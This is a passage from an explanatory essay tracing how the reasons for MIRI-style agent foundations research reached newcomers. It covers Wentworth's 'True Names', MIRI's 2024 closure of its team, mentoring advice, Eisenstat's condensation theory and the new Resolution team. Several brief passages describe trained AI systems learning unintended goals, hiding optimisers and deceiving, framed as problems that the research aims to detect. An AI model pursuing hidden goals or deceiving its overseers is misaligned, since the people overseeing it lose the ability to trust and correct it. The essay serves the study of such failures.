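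The approval of Bensinger, a MIRI employee, is good evidence that Rice had recovered MIRI's general reasons. Confirmation from Yudkowsky, Soares or Demski would have been stronger evidence, but the paper's acknowledgements do not list any of them as having commented. If MIRI's researchers had different reasons from one another, no single reconstruction could have matched them all.

### Wentworth's new grounds

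Wentworth gave his own motivation in *Why Agent Foundations? An Overly Abstract Explanation* (2022). He began with two ways that training an AI system can go wrong. In a failure of outer alignment, the developers train the system towards a target that differs from what they want. In a failure of inner alignment, the target is right, but the system learns a different goal that happens to produce good behaviour during training.

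In both cases, something that usually goes along with what people want stops doing so when a system optimises for it. Wentworth responded by looking for what he called True Names, mathematical definitions that still capture an idea under strong optimisation.

Correlation and mutual information, two ways of measuring an information leak, show the difference. Suppose a secret number is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, and a program publishes its square. The correlation between the secret and the published number is zero, because −1 and 1 cancel out. But anyone who sees a 0 knows the secret, and a 1 rules out 0. If a designer searched thousands of programs for the most informative one with no correlation, the result would tend to be a program with a leak like this one. Mutual information measures how much one quantity reveals about another. In this example it is log₂ 3 − ⅔, or about 0.92 bits,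 out of the 1.58 bits needed to identify the secret. It is zero only when the published number reveals nothing about the secret, so a designer who required zero mutual information would not end up with a leak like this one.

Wentworth thought developers would need a True Name for "optimiser" to be sure of finding any hidden optimiser when they inspected a trained system. He expected agency to break down into simpler concepts such as optimisation, goals and world models, which researchers would also have to define.

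Wentworth's argument supplies a step that MIRI's papers often left out. Soares had explained why an agent must guess the results of computations it can't finish, but not how understanding this would help people direct the agent. Wentworth describes a specific use for the theory, one that applies to a neural network nobody designed in detail. His argument still depends on concepts like "goal" having robust definitions, and mutual information may be an unusually favourable example. A definition could also be correct but impossible to check in a network with billions of parameters.

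Wentworth came to these questions partly through economics. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), a podcast interview, he said he had been struck by coherence theorems. Under these theorems, a system acts as though it were maximising expected utility if nobody can extract money from it through a series of trades. Since it is very hard to extract money from a financial market, he asked what a market's utility function was, and found that economists had shown that even an ideal market need not have one.

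An example with two traders shows how this could happen. They own a portfolio together and change it only if at least one of them prefers the change and neither objects. Ann prefers portfolio A and Bob prefers portfolio B, so whichever one they hold, one of them vetoes a switch to the other. A single utility function would therefore have to rate A and B equally. Both traders prefer A plus a dollar to A alone, so the function would have to rate A plus a dollar above B. But Bob still prefers B and vetoes that switch, so no utility function fits the pair's choices. Even so, no series of trades can bring them back to their original portfolio with less money, because every trade they accept makes at least one of them better off and neither worse off.

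The puzzle is about what real agents are like, whereas much of MIRI's early work was about how an ideal agent should reason. Wentworth and Scott Garrabrant debated in public how deep this difference went. Garrabrant thought MIRI had always been trying to understand agency in general, and had studied proof-based agents because those were the ones it could prove things about. The researchers were almost all different from one period to the next, but the subject had stayed the same. He thought this was because agency was a natural topic that different people would arrive at on their own, rather than because each group had learned it from the one before.

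Wentworth agreed that a general theory lay behind MIRI's work, but thought that developing one had seldom been the main aim. He doubted that the theory of tiling agents would apply well to a bacterium. He thought logical induction probably would, but that it was mainly useful for problems about agents that reason about themselves. Garrabrant suggested that the two of them might disagree about how central self-reference is to agency. Wentworth agreed, and said that if he had considered self-reference the main obstacle, his own research would have looked much more like MIRI's. Each endorsed the other's research.

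Wentworth's essay recovers MIRI's overall reason for wanting a theory of agents, and a senior MIRI researcher recognised Wentworth's aims as close to his own. But the essay replaces MIRI's reasons for working on many of the particular problems. Someone who had read only the essay would understand why a researcher might try to define an optimiser, but would have no special reason to work on the Löbian obstacle. If Garrabrant was right that people arrive at agency on their own, his agreement with Wentworth is only weak evidence that MIRI had passed on its reasons in writing. A reader may have rediscovered those reasons and taken mainly vocabulary from the texts.

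Many newcomers now encounter Wentworth's version first. In February 2026, LessWrong's *Agent foundations* topic page listed his essay above both "Embedded Agency" and "The Rocket Alignment Problem".

### Understanding the case and joining the field

Reading a good account of the motivation did not make it much easier to start work. In January 2022 Chris Leong described the obstacles in *Challenges with Breaking into MIRI-Style Research*. MIRI did not seem to be running internships or its workshops for computer scientists, and it was publishing much less. Leong supported the decision to publish less because he took the dangers of sharing some ideas seriously. These obstacles mattered more because, according to *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field*, MIRI had for a decade or more been the default place for anyone newly worried about AI to apply.

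Leong compared this with safety research on machine learning. A newcomer to that field could use well-made study materials, take a master's degree and a PhD, or earn a living in industry while building relevant skills. If they failed as a safety researcher, they could still get a well-paid job. Someone entering agent foundations would probably need savings to cover three to twelve months of independent study, and might end up with knowledge that no employer outside the field wanted. They would also have no good way to tell whether they had talent for it. Academic reviewers give detailed criticism and their approval is respected elsewhere, whereas votes on a forum partly reflect how popular or accessible a post is.

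Leong wrote in a footnote that he was still largely undecided about whether agent foundations mattered, and was pursuing it mostly because he thought he was comparatively well suited to it. So a person may join the field without first accepting the case for it, and the number of new researchers does not measure how many people the arguments persuaded.

One commenter accepted Leong's facts but disagreed about the cause. The commenter argued that the field was preparadigmatic, so its researchers did not yet know which skills to teach or how to judge one another's work. MIRI's internships and workshops had produced few new theorists. A standard course would probably teach the wrong things. Newcomers had to find their own way because the research consisted largely of finding new ways to think, and an easier route would select people less suited to it.

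Leong replied that some of the obstacles favored people who had savings or lived near San Francisco, which has little to do with originality. He also pointed out that philosophy has no agreed framework either, so its teachers introduce students to many perspectives in the hope that some will inspire them. The lack of shared methods may explain why nobody could write a definitive textbook, but it didn't prevent people from collecting the main arguments, as Rice and Manheim were doing at about the same time.

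The same commenter said most people doing this research thought most of the others were taking entirely the wrong approach. Another commenter had noticed this too, and said the forum rewarded people more for finding faults in other approaches than for developing their own. If so, a newcomer who asked several researchers why their work mattered might well get incompatible answers.

Another reply was evidently from Shah, who wrote the Alignment Newsletter and had drafted a summary of Rice's post for it in 2020. Leong had suggested that general programmes such as the newsletter might not be able to assess MIRI-style work. Shah answered that he had summarised nearly everything substantial that MIRI had made public in recent years, and thought he had understood it better than most outsiders who had engaged with it. He had also offered to help MIRI summarise new work, but stopped reminding it of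 the offer once it began keeping its research private by default.

Demski had agreed in an earlier exchange with Shah that Shah had found a real point of disagreement, so there is more than Shah's own word to suggest that he understood the research. That makes him a clear example of an outsider who learned the case from public sources and from talking with the researchers whose work he was assessing, and still rejected it. He had also read far more than most newcomers could be expected to.

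Other replies suggest that few people were interested. One commenter, a strong supporter of agent foundations, recalled a session on AI safety at a recent effective altruism conference, with about twelve tables, each for a different topic. Nearly all were full, but only two people sat at the agent foundations table. A single session is weak evidence, and the people at the other tables may have known the arguments and preferred another topic.

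The commenter thought universities had many people with relevant skills. Some mathematicians, for example, already studied Garrabrant's Cartesian frames under the name Chu spaces. But many academics still thought it silly to worry about advanced AI. The commenter wanted MIRI to invite prominent academics for sabbaticals and to set up a long-term programme where students could learn its published research in person. The commenter had already argued for something like a PhD apprenticeship to people at MIRI, who had shown little interest. Another participant hoped a new mentoring programme would help.

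## 2022 to 2026: who passes the reasons on now

In January 2022, Chris Leong described the obstacles to entering the field and called the subject "MIRI-style research". By mid-2024, MIRI no longer had an agent foundations team. Since then, newcomers have had to learn the reasons for the research from former MIRI employees, independent researchers and a few young organisations, who do not all give the same reasons.

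### The end of MIRI's team

MIRI's theoretical research continued after the private projects failed in 2020, although it suffered when the team went remote and its membership changed. MIRI's 2024 strategy update then put policy and public communication ahead of research. MIRI had lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time, and the public had taken warnings about extinction more seriously than MIRI expected. When MIRI polled most of its researchers in autumn 2023, their median estimate was that artificial general intelligence would arrive in nine years. One member of staff dissented in the update, arguing that research was still what MIRI did best in the longer run.

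In its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), MIRI still promised to keep supporting "various technical research programs". Two months later MIRI (2024) announced that Scott Garrabrant and the rest of the agent foundations team would leave at the end of June to work independently. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky had set up and sponsored the team, but had grown more pessimistic about such work producing significant results soon enough. MIRI's leaders had considered changing the team's focus, or letting it raise its own money as a separate group under MIRI's legal umbrella. They praised the team's "stellar work" but decided against both options.

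The announcement gives lack of time as the reason, so someone could accept the whole argument for agent foundations and still agree with the decision. But MIRI was now campaigning for a halt to AI development, which would provide more time. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of MIRI's newsletter asked why MIRI would not at least sponsor research on problems that somebody would have to solve during the halt. Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied that its leaders "didn't have enough aggregate hope in Agent Foundations in particular" to keep supporting it, though he was glad the research existed.

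His reply suggests that the leaders had doubts about more than the schedule. The strategy update partly explains why. Soares and Yudkowsky thought people should not attempt alignment at their present level of intelligence, but should first find ways to enhance human minds and then leave the problem to the enhanced people. The commenter had anticipated this and thought one would still want to give those people as much earlier work as possible. Neither the newsletter nor Bensinger's reply identifies which step, if any, in the original case for the research MIRI's leaders had stopped believing.

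### What others concluded

In December 2024 John Wentworth published a postmortem of the alignment field that criticised researchers for "streetlighting", or choosing problems because they are easy to work on. A reply, evidently from Vanessa Kosoy, added a cause he had left out. MIRI had pioneered and promoted agent foundations, so when it "essentially declared defeat", many people took this to mean that every such approach was doomed. MIRI's extreme pessimism also made it easy to think that if MIRI was right, everyone was doomed anyway, so one might as well assume it was wrong.

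Kosoy thought that any serious approach to alignment needed the general aims of agent foundations. She blamed MIRI's limited progress partly on its own habits, including poor organisation and too little attention to learning theory, complexity theory and control theory. She had mostly not felt comfortable making these criticisms while MIRI funded her research, although it never pressed her to keep quiet.

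At least one person did reason the way she described, arguing in another forum thread that MIRI had plenty of money in reserve and chose not to spend it on technical research. The judgement of such an experienced organisation, this person said, ought to count. Someone replied that MIRI's own line of work might well yield little, but that this was no reason to give up on all agent foundations, and named several other lines that looked promising. One was Wentworth's research on natural abstractions, the idea that different minds looking at the same world will tend to form the same concepts.

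MIRI's retreat is weak evidence that nobody can develop the theory, because its attempt was small. In his exchange with Wentworth about what MIRI had been studying, Garrabrant estimated that over a decade it had employed an average of about four agent foundations researchers whose progress outsiders could judge. That is roughly forty person-years, or two years' work for a university department of twenty.

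Kosoy gave no estimate of how many people MIRI's retreat had put off, and the success of large language models probably discouraged some people too. In 2023, a year before MIRI closed its team, a forum essay defending mathematical safety research already complained that language models had made many people forget about mathematics.

### Working without an institution

One supporter of the team at first thought MIRI was making a serious mistake and drafted an open letter against the decision. After talking to the researchers, the supporter concluded that they would be better off with a home of their own than in an organisation that had little hope for their work. The Agent Foundations Field Network (AFFINE) applied for grants on behalf of several of them but received only relatively small amounts, and the researchers mostly continued to apply separately.

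Abram Demski was one of them. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (Demski, August 2024), he reported that he had been out of a job for a little over a month and had opened an account through which readers could pay him directly. A commenter calculated that he would need hundreds of supporters at his highest support level to make up a salary. He had spent much of his research time that year on the discussions that ended with the team's closure, and then on looking for funding.

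Demski also thought that MIRI's nondisclosure policy had slowed it down considerably, because secretive research lacks the feedback that public research gets. Some of his colleagues disagreed. He had also never been clear how private results were going to help, beyond the idea that if MIRI came up with something good enough, "something would happen". He now planned to write more in public and to hold more of his research calls as open discussions. For newcomers, the calls may be more useful than the papers, because listeners can hear which ideas a researcher tries and why he drops them.

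The comments contain a small example of a reason getting across. Demski's main programme was still tiling, which he described as the question of when one intelligence can trust another. A reader asked whether "tiling" meant something like high-fidelity copying, a plausible misreading of the word. It took two short paragraphs to explain that an AI might change almost everything about itself and keep only the properties that matter for safety, and that the difficulty lies in trusting the new version rather than in copying the old one.

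Other groups started from Wentworth's version of the case. Orthogonal, a European nonprofit, announced that it would pursue agent foundations through "formal alignment" and might also hire people to look for useful "true names" of the kind he had described. It expected significant progress within months to years, far more optimistic than anything MIRI had said on the subject for a long time.

### How closely should the research follow alignment?

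The people trying to build the field had already begun to disagree about how to present it. In 2023 Ammann, Gietelink Oldenziel and MacDermott, in *What's next for the field of Agent Foundations*, assumed the research was valuable and discussed how to strengthen it. They used the term "agent foundations" for something broader than MIRI's traditional work in logic and decision theory, and one of them wondered whether the name was cursed.

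Matt MacDermott gave his own reasons for agent foundations research in three steps. First, he argued, most stories about misaligned AI involve agents that pursue goals people would rather they didn't. Second, existing mathematical theories of agency are not much use for understanding or preventing this. Third, better theories seem within reach, mainly because few people have spent much time looking for them. He acknowledged that the third step is the controversial one. His version is easier to follow than the arguments that MIRI gave Daniel Dewey in 2016 and 2017, but it gives no reason to study logical uncertainty or any other particular problem.

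MacDermott wanted junior people who had read a lot about alignment to work as assistants to established academics in fields such as information theory. He called this "Reverse MATS", after a programme in which senior alignment researchers mentor junior ones. The assistant would supply points that everyone in alignment knows but a busy professor could miss, such as that a system does not necessarily adopt its training signal as its goal. He proposed approaching academics individually, but doubted that there was a good introduction to send them that made a common-sense case for basic research on agency. By then the 2014 agenda, "Embedded Agency" and Wentworth's essay had all been public for at least a year. His complaint was partly that academics have to justify their projects to colleagues, and a forum post is little help with that.

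Nora Ammann worried less about who made the introductions than about people becoming absorbed in the puzzles of agency without any way of connecting them to AI risk, which she had seen happen. Some questions about agency matter more for alignment than others, and she wanted a strong enough "signal" from alignment to guide which ones researchers pursued. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel similarly warned against researchers who use "alignment" as a label for whatever they already wanted to study. But he thought that academics join a field when they see a tractable, interesting problem that their own methods could solve, which is an argument for presenting the puzzles first.

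A commenter under *What's next for the field of Agent Foundations* argued instead that the field's connection to AI alignment is historical and motivational, and should not be technical. Its founders came from alignment and hoped to make progress on it. The commenter compared agent foundations to climate science. Climate scientists often enter the field to reduce the harm from climate change, but their job is to find out how the climate works, and journals don't reject their papers for failing to cut emissions. Likewise, agent foundations researchers should study how stable goals are, or whether a system can optimise strongly within limits, and leave the question of what humans value to another field. They would choose a problem because the answer might help with alignment, return to that judgement from time to time, and otherwise follow curiosity.

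Ammann could accept much of this, since the commenter also wanted researchers to keep checking whether their problems were useful. The comparison with climate science works less well for newcomers. Anyone can see why a theory of rainfall matters to the study of climate change, so a student loses little if the papers leave out the explanation. In agent foundations, the choice of problem depends on judgements that insiders have found hard to explain, and newcomers never see those judgements if the papers record only the daily work.

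Another commenter defended research with no clear path to impact, saying that many great scientists had worked that way before they had a theory. Someone else objected to recruiting people merely in the hope that they would bring completely new approaches. This person asked how anyone could be interested in agent foundations without some view on which problems are interesting, and wanted the field's researchers to name the most important problems as specifically as they could and argue about the list.

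The discussion under the 2023 essay in defence of mathematical research shows that even sympathetic readers were hard to convince. The essay claimed that machine learning researchers often investigated problems that foundational work had identified years before. A reader asked for examples, and the author gave two. Researchers who study the inner workings of neural networks do so partly out of concern about deception, and work on trained systems that learn the wrong goal drew on Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being reliable once people aim at it. The reader replied that the early work on deception and Goodhart's law had been conceptual rather than mathematical. This is a good objection, because the examples support the claim that thinking about imaginary agents can be useful but do little to show that proving theorems about them is.

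Two other people in that discussion gave conflicting reasons for agent foundations. A mathematician expected alignment to arrive in waves, with agent foundations mattering in the later ones, as AI systems came closer to being ideal agents. The mathematician compared it to quantum mechanics, a strange theory that becomes indispensable once ordinary intuition fails. On this view, the distance between the theory and present systems is to be expected. The other person replied that agent foundations concerned agents that exist today, including animals, markets, large organisations and language models, and that researchers had mostly studied ideal agents because the mathematics for realistic ones did not yet exist. This would make the distance a defect that researchers are trying to remove.

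### "You cannot read the understanding that you need"

In November 2025 Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (who posts as tsvibt), a former MIRI researcher and co-author of the logical induction paper, published advice for people who want to work on the hardest parts of alignment. He had spent about a decade on the problem and had mentored a number of others, "with unknown success". He did not particularly recommend working on it, because he thought stopping the development of advanced AI was more important.

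He advised those who insisted to stop reading fairly soon. The field had neither solved its problems nor stated them well, so newcomers could not look up a list of them. "You cannot read the understanding that you need," he wrote. He advised newcomers to study what others had learned but defer to them as little as possible, especially on background questions that determine what they investigate. People often work for years from assumptions they never examined, and by then they have built careers on them.

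Benson-Tilsen recommended an exercise instead of reading. The newcomer invents a complete proposal for a safe and useful AI, then looks for the fundamental reason it cannot work, and does this perhaps five or ten times as often as seems natural. He preferred complete proposals to single components because someone who works only on components won't learn to spot "shell games", in which a proposal seems to succeed because its designer has moved the hard part somewhere else. A person who had found the fundamental flaw in several proposals would have encountered firsthand the difficulties that MIRI's papers tended to leave unexplained.

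He told mentors to hold back for the same reason. A climbing coach who says "put your foot here" helps with one climb, but one who says "try a wider range of moves" also helps with the next. Mentors should not tell a student whose opinion to adopt on a key question, because the student would mainly learn to adopt opinions.

This advice is easier to apply to research ability than to motivation. A text can explain why somebody would want a theory of limited reasoning without equipping the reader to develop one. But if Benson-Tilsen is right that existing lists leave out the important problems, a newcomer who learned all of MIRI's reasons from its writing would have learned the reasons for a partly mistaken selection. Kosoy and Benson-Tilsen also disagree about what the real problems look like. Both warn against looking under the streetlight. Kosoy thinks avoiding it means developing mathematical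 theory and running experiments designed to test that theory. Benson-Tilsen wrote that people who talk only about "nice, empirical, mathematical things" are the ones under the streetlight. MIRI had supported both of them for years, and a newcomer who consulted both would get conflicting advice.

One reader was thrilled by the advice and wrote that its call for original thinking about a barely defined problem made them want to contribute. But they also thought that if the problems are hard to recognise, the ability to solve them is too, and that talented people from other fields would have to spend years on more conventional safety research before anyone took them seriously.

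Benson-Tilsen agreed that this was a big problem and did not know what to do about it. He had spent perhaps tens of hours telling enthusiastic newcomers that they probably did not yet see how the problem was hard, so they could not judge whether they would want to work on it. Their motivation would have to change, even if it did not weaken. He had suggested to about ten people that they take some job, spend five hours a week on alignment from scratch, write about it, and do more if they made progress. He did not know whether this had worked for anyone, except perhaps for some who ended up at MIRI, such as himself and a colleague named Sam. He guessed that people who took jobs in conventional AI safety tended to adopt their employers' opinions and lose the energy for anything else.

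This was a weak test because it involved only ten people and nobody followed up on them. The two successes he could name had also joined an organisation where they had many people to talk to. He also suggested paying newcomers to investigate the problem independently for one to four years. He called this expensive for everyone involved, but it was his best guess at how to find out who could contribute.

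### Condensation

The field's most discussed recent result shows in more detail how reasons are passed on now. Sam Eisenstat, who had earlier solved a version of the tiling problem, published "Condensation: a theory of concepts" in 2025. In November of that year, Demski (2025) set out to popularise it in *Condensation*, explaining the central idea with a story about an information desk.

Visitors come to the desk with one or more questions from a known list. The clerks have memorised nothing, so they fetch notebooks. Each notebook is tagged with the questions it is relevant to, and a clerk must fetch every notebook tagged with any of the visitor's questions. The aim is to keep the pile as small as possible.

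Suppose one question is about fluid mechanics and another is about the growth of animal populations. Each needs 10 pages of its own material, and both need the same 20 pages on differential equations. Nobody can shorten any of this. The table gives the number of pages a clerk has to fetch under three arrangements.

| Arrangement | One question | Both questions |
|---|---|---|
| A complete 30-page notebook for each question | 30 | 60 |
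| A single 40-page notebook for everything | 40 | 40 |
| A shared 20-page notebook and two 10-page ones | 30 | 40 |

Ordinary data compression is like the second arrangement. It keeps the total short, but a reader usually has to unpack all of it before using any part. The third arrangement does at least as well as the others in both columns, and its shared notebook corresponds to what people would call a concept.

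Eisenstat proved that different people who organise the same material nearly as well as possible will arrive at nearly equivalent concepts. The two-question case shows why this is plausible. Suppose somebody else matches the last row with a shared notebook of t pages and separate ones of a and b pages. Then t + a = 30, t + b = 30 and t + a + b = 40, so a and b are both 10 and t is 20. The contents are fixed too. The answer on fluid mechanics contains 30 pages of information and the clerk fetches exactly 30 pages to give it, so those pages have no room for anything the answer doesn't determine. The same is true of the answer on populations. The shared notebook can therefore contain only what the two answers have in common, which is the 20 pages on differential equations, perhaps in different notation.

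In the paper, random variables take the place of notebooks, and entropy, the standard measure of average information, takes the place of page counts. If X and Y are the answers, T is the shared variable, and A and B are the separate ones, the arrangement is perfect for a visitor with both questions when

H(T) + H(A | T) + H(B | T) = H(X, Y).

The left side is the amount of information needed to fetch everything, given that a clerk who already has T can use it to interpret A and B. The right side is the least information that could answer both questions. For repeated tosses of a coin with an unknown bias, the shared variable is the bias, and the separate variables record what remains random about each toss.

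The theorem matters for alignment because people want to know whether an AI system's concepts correspond to their own. If people and the system both organise their knowledge efficiently, it should be possible to translate between their concepts, and someone inspecting the system would have reason to expect familiar ideas inside. This requires that the same questions matter to both, and that the world's information can be organised well, which is the case Eisenstat studies. The theory also counts only the information retrieved and ignores the time and computation that thinking takes, although these are what made logical uncertainty a problem. Experiments are needed to find out whether trained neural networks organise their knowledge in anything like this way.

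Several people have written down the motivation for condensation, and their reasons differ. Demski first presented it as an account of how to introduce hidden variables to explain data, then gave a reason of his own. He had long thought that computer science had something like a theory of universal algorithms and ought to have a matching theory of universal data structures, and condensation was the first work he had seen that felt like progress towards one. He developed some of these ideas further in *Condensation and Relevance* (Demski, 2026), after conversations with Eisenstat. Gillen and Chiang (2026) began *A summary of Condensation* with the question of what a concept is, and told readers short of time that they could skim the paper just for its motivation.

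Kirchner (2026), in *Elementary Condensation*, described coming to the theory of condensation by reading the paper on it. The paper was forty pages of mathematics, but the claim in its abstract was so clean that he assumed he must be misreading it. He had already written about something close to Wentworth's natural abstractions, which condensation resembles, and he wanted to see why people on LessWrong liked it. So the paper was enough to interest an outsider and lead him to explain the theory to others, though he already had most of the background and knew that insiders were excited.

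In 2026 Eisenstat began a series, *Research directions in condensation*, surveying how he would like to see the theory develop. MIRI had seldom done this for its results. Without such a survey, someone who has mastered a theorem usually has to guess which extension its discoverer would consider worthwhile.

### People who came in after 2022

Alex Altair recorded his reasons more fully than most recent entrants. He had worked independently on agent foundations since the beginning of 2022. In *My research agenda in agent foundations*, Altair (2023) described his level of mathematics as about that of someone halfway through the first term of graduate school. His main argument was that theory is unusually important because people may get only one chance to build a safe superintelligent system. He referred readers to Yudkowsky's dialogue about rockets for an analogy. He thought one more person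 would do more good by working to slow AI down than by studying agent foundations, but that he himself was better suited to theory.

Altair largely chose his own problems. He wanted to define optimisation and to find out how to tell whether a trained system contains an optimiser. He left decision theory alone because MIRI had covered it comparatively well and it had never interested him much. He evidently drew on the general case for agent foundations that MIRI and others had written, and on his sense of his own abilities, but did not adopt MIRI's list of problems. But he wished there were "a better explainer" of what agent foundations is and why people think it valuable.

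Two commenters on his agenda disagreed about whether anyone could teach him the rest. One wrote that nobody really understands what research taste is or how to get it, and that demanding quick feedback would push people towards safe topics. Einstein, for example, sensed at sixteen that something was strange about light but needed about ten years to turn this into a theory. The other commenter thought research taste was less mysterious, and that people mostly lacked it because acquiring it takes deliberate effort.

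Altair's group, Dovetail, has since begun a draft wiki for newcomers. In its entry on deconfusion, Dovetail explains the motivation in one sentence, saying that researchers tend to believe robust practical solutions will require clearer concepts first, and refers the reader to another page for the argument. The site's *Contributors* page includes accounts of how two of the people involved arrived. Alfred Harwood, who had a doctorate in physics, became interested in agent foundations after taking part in AI Safety Camp in January 2024. José Pedro Faustino, an undergraduate in São Paulo, first heard about AI safety at a camp for Brazilian students. Both met the subject through a programme rather than a paper, though it is unclear from the page whether a person or a reading list persuaded them.

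### A new team with an old reading list

In June 2026 the research regained an institutional home. Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 461* that members of the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team had joined with Timaeus, an alignment theory group, to form a nonprofit called Sequent. Two weeks after the launch, Irving announced in *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform* that Sequent would be renamed Resolution because a company had recently taken that name. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, the grant consists of $108 million plus $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, used to fund MIRI. The grant supports a broad range of theory and experiment, and the announcement doesn't mention agent foundations.

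The new agent foundations team consists of Demski, Eisenstat, Garrabrant, Kaarel Hänni and Jeremy Gillen. At least the first three used to work at MIRI. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Gillen promised research "in the spirit of" MIRI's and briefly argued that AI developers, unlike engineers in most fields, can't reason precisely about situations they haven't yet seen and design for them. A theory of agents might let people ask sharper questions about how a superintelligent system will behave after it has learned a great deal, modified itself and dealt with other agents. Gillen also gave curiosity as a motive, because researchers without it tend to drift away from the deepest confusions.

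He also accepted much of the pessimism that had led MIRI to close its team. He thought the work was unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence came soon, and that delaying superintelligence was generally a higher priority. MIRI's leaders and Gillen held nearly the same view of when superintelligence would arrive but drew different conclusions, which suggests that belief in the research depends on more than that forecast.

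Gillen referred readers to "Embedded Agency" for most of the motivation and to the papers in MIRI's old technical agenda for more background. "Embedded Agency" deliberately leaves out most of the argument about usefulness, so a newcomer who follows this advice will have to learn how the research connects to alignment mainly from Gillen's own paragraph or from the older agenda.

In its launch announcement, Resolution is unusually frank that writing leaves out the judgement about which theorems to prove. It calls this judgement tacit knowledge, which people acquire "through long experience and intensive mentorship". It hopes eventually to pass some of this on to AI systems by gathering experts, having them exercise their taste many times and collecting data the systems could learn from. It concedes that nobody knows how to transfer the ability to recognise good taste in others. Resolution also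 hopes to apply ideas from ambitious programmes such as agent foundations to existing language models. This would tie the work more closely to present systems than Gillen's emphasis on curiosity would require.

In the same announcement, Resolution says it does not currently plan to recruit people who still need substantial mentoring, and admits that this could reduce their opportunities. It was talking to other organisations that would focus on training. Gillen's team intended to recruit experienced researchers first and take on interns and junior researchers later.
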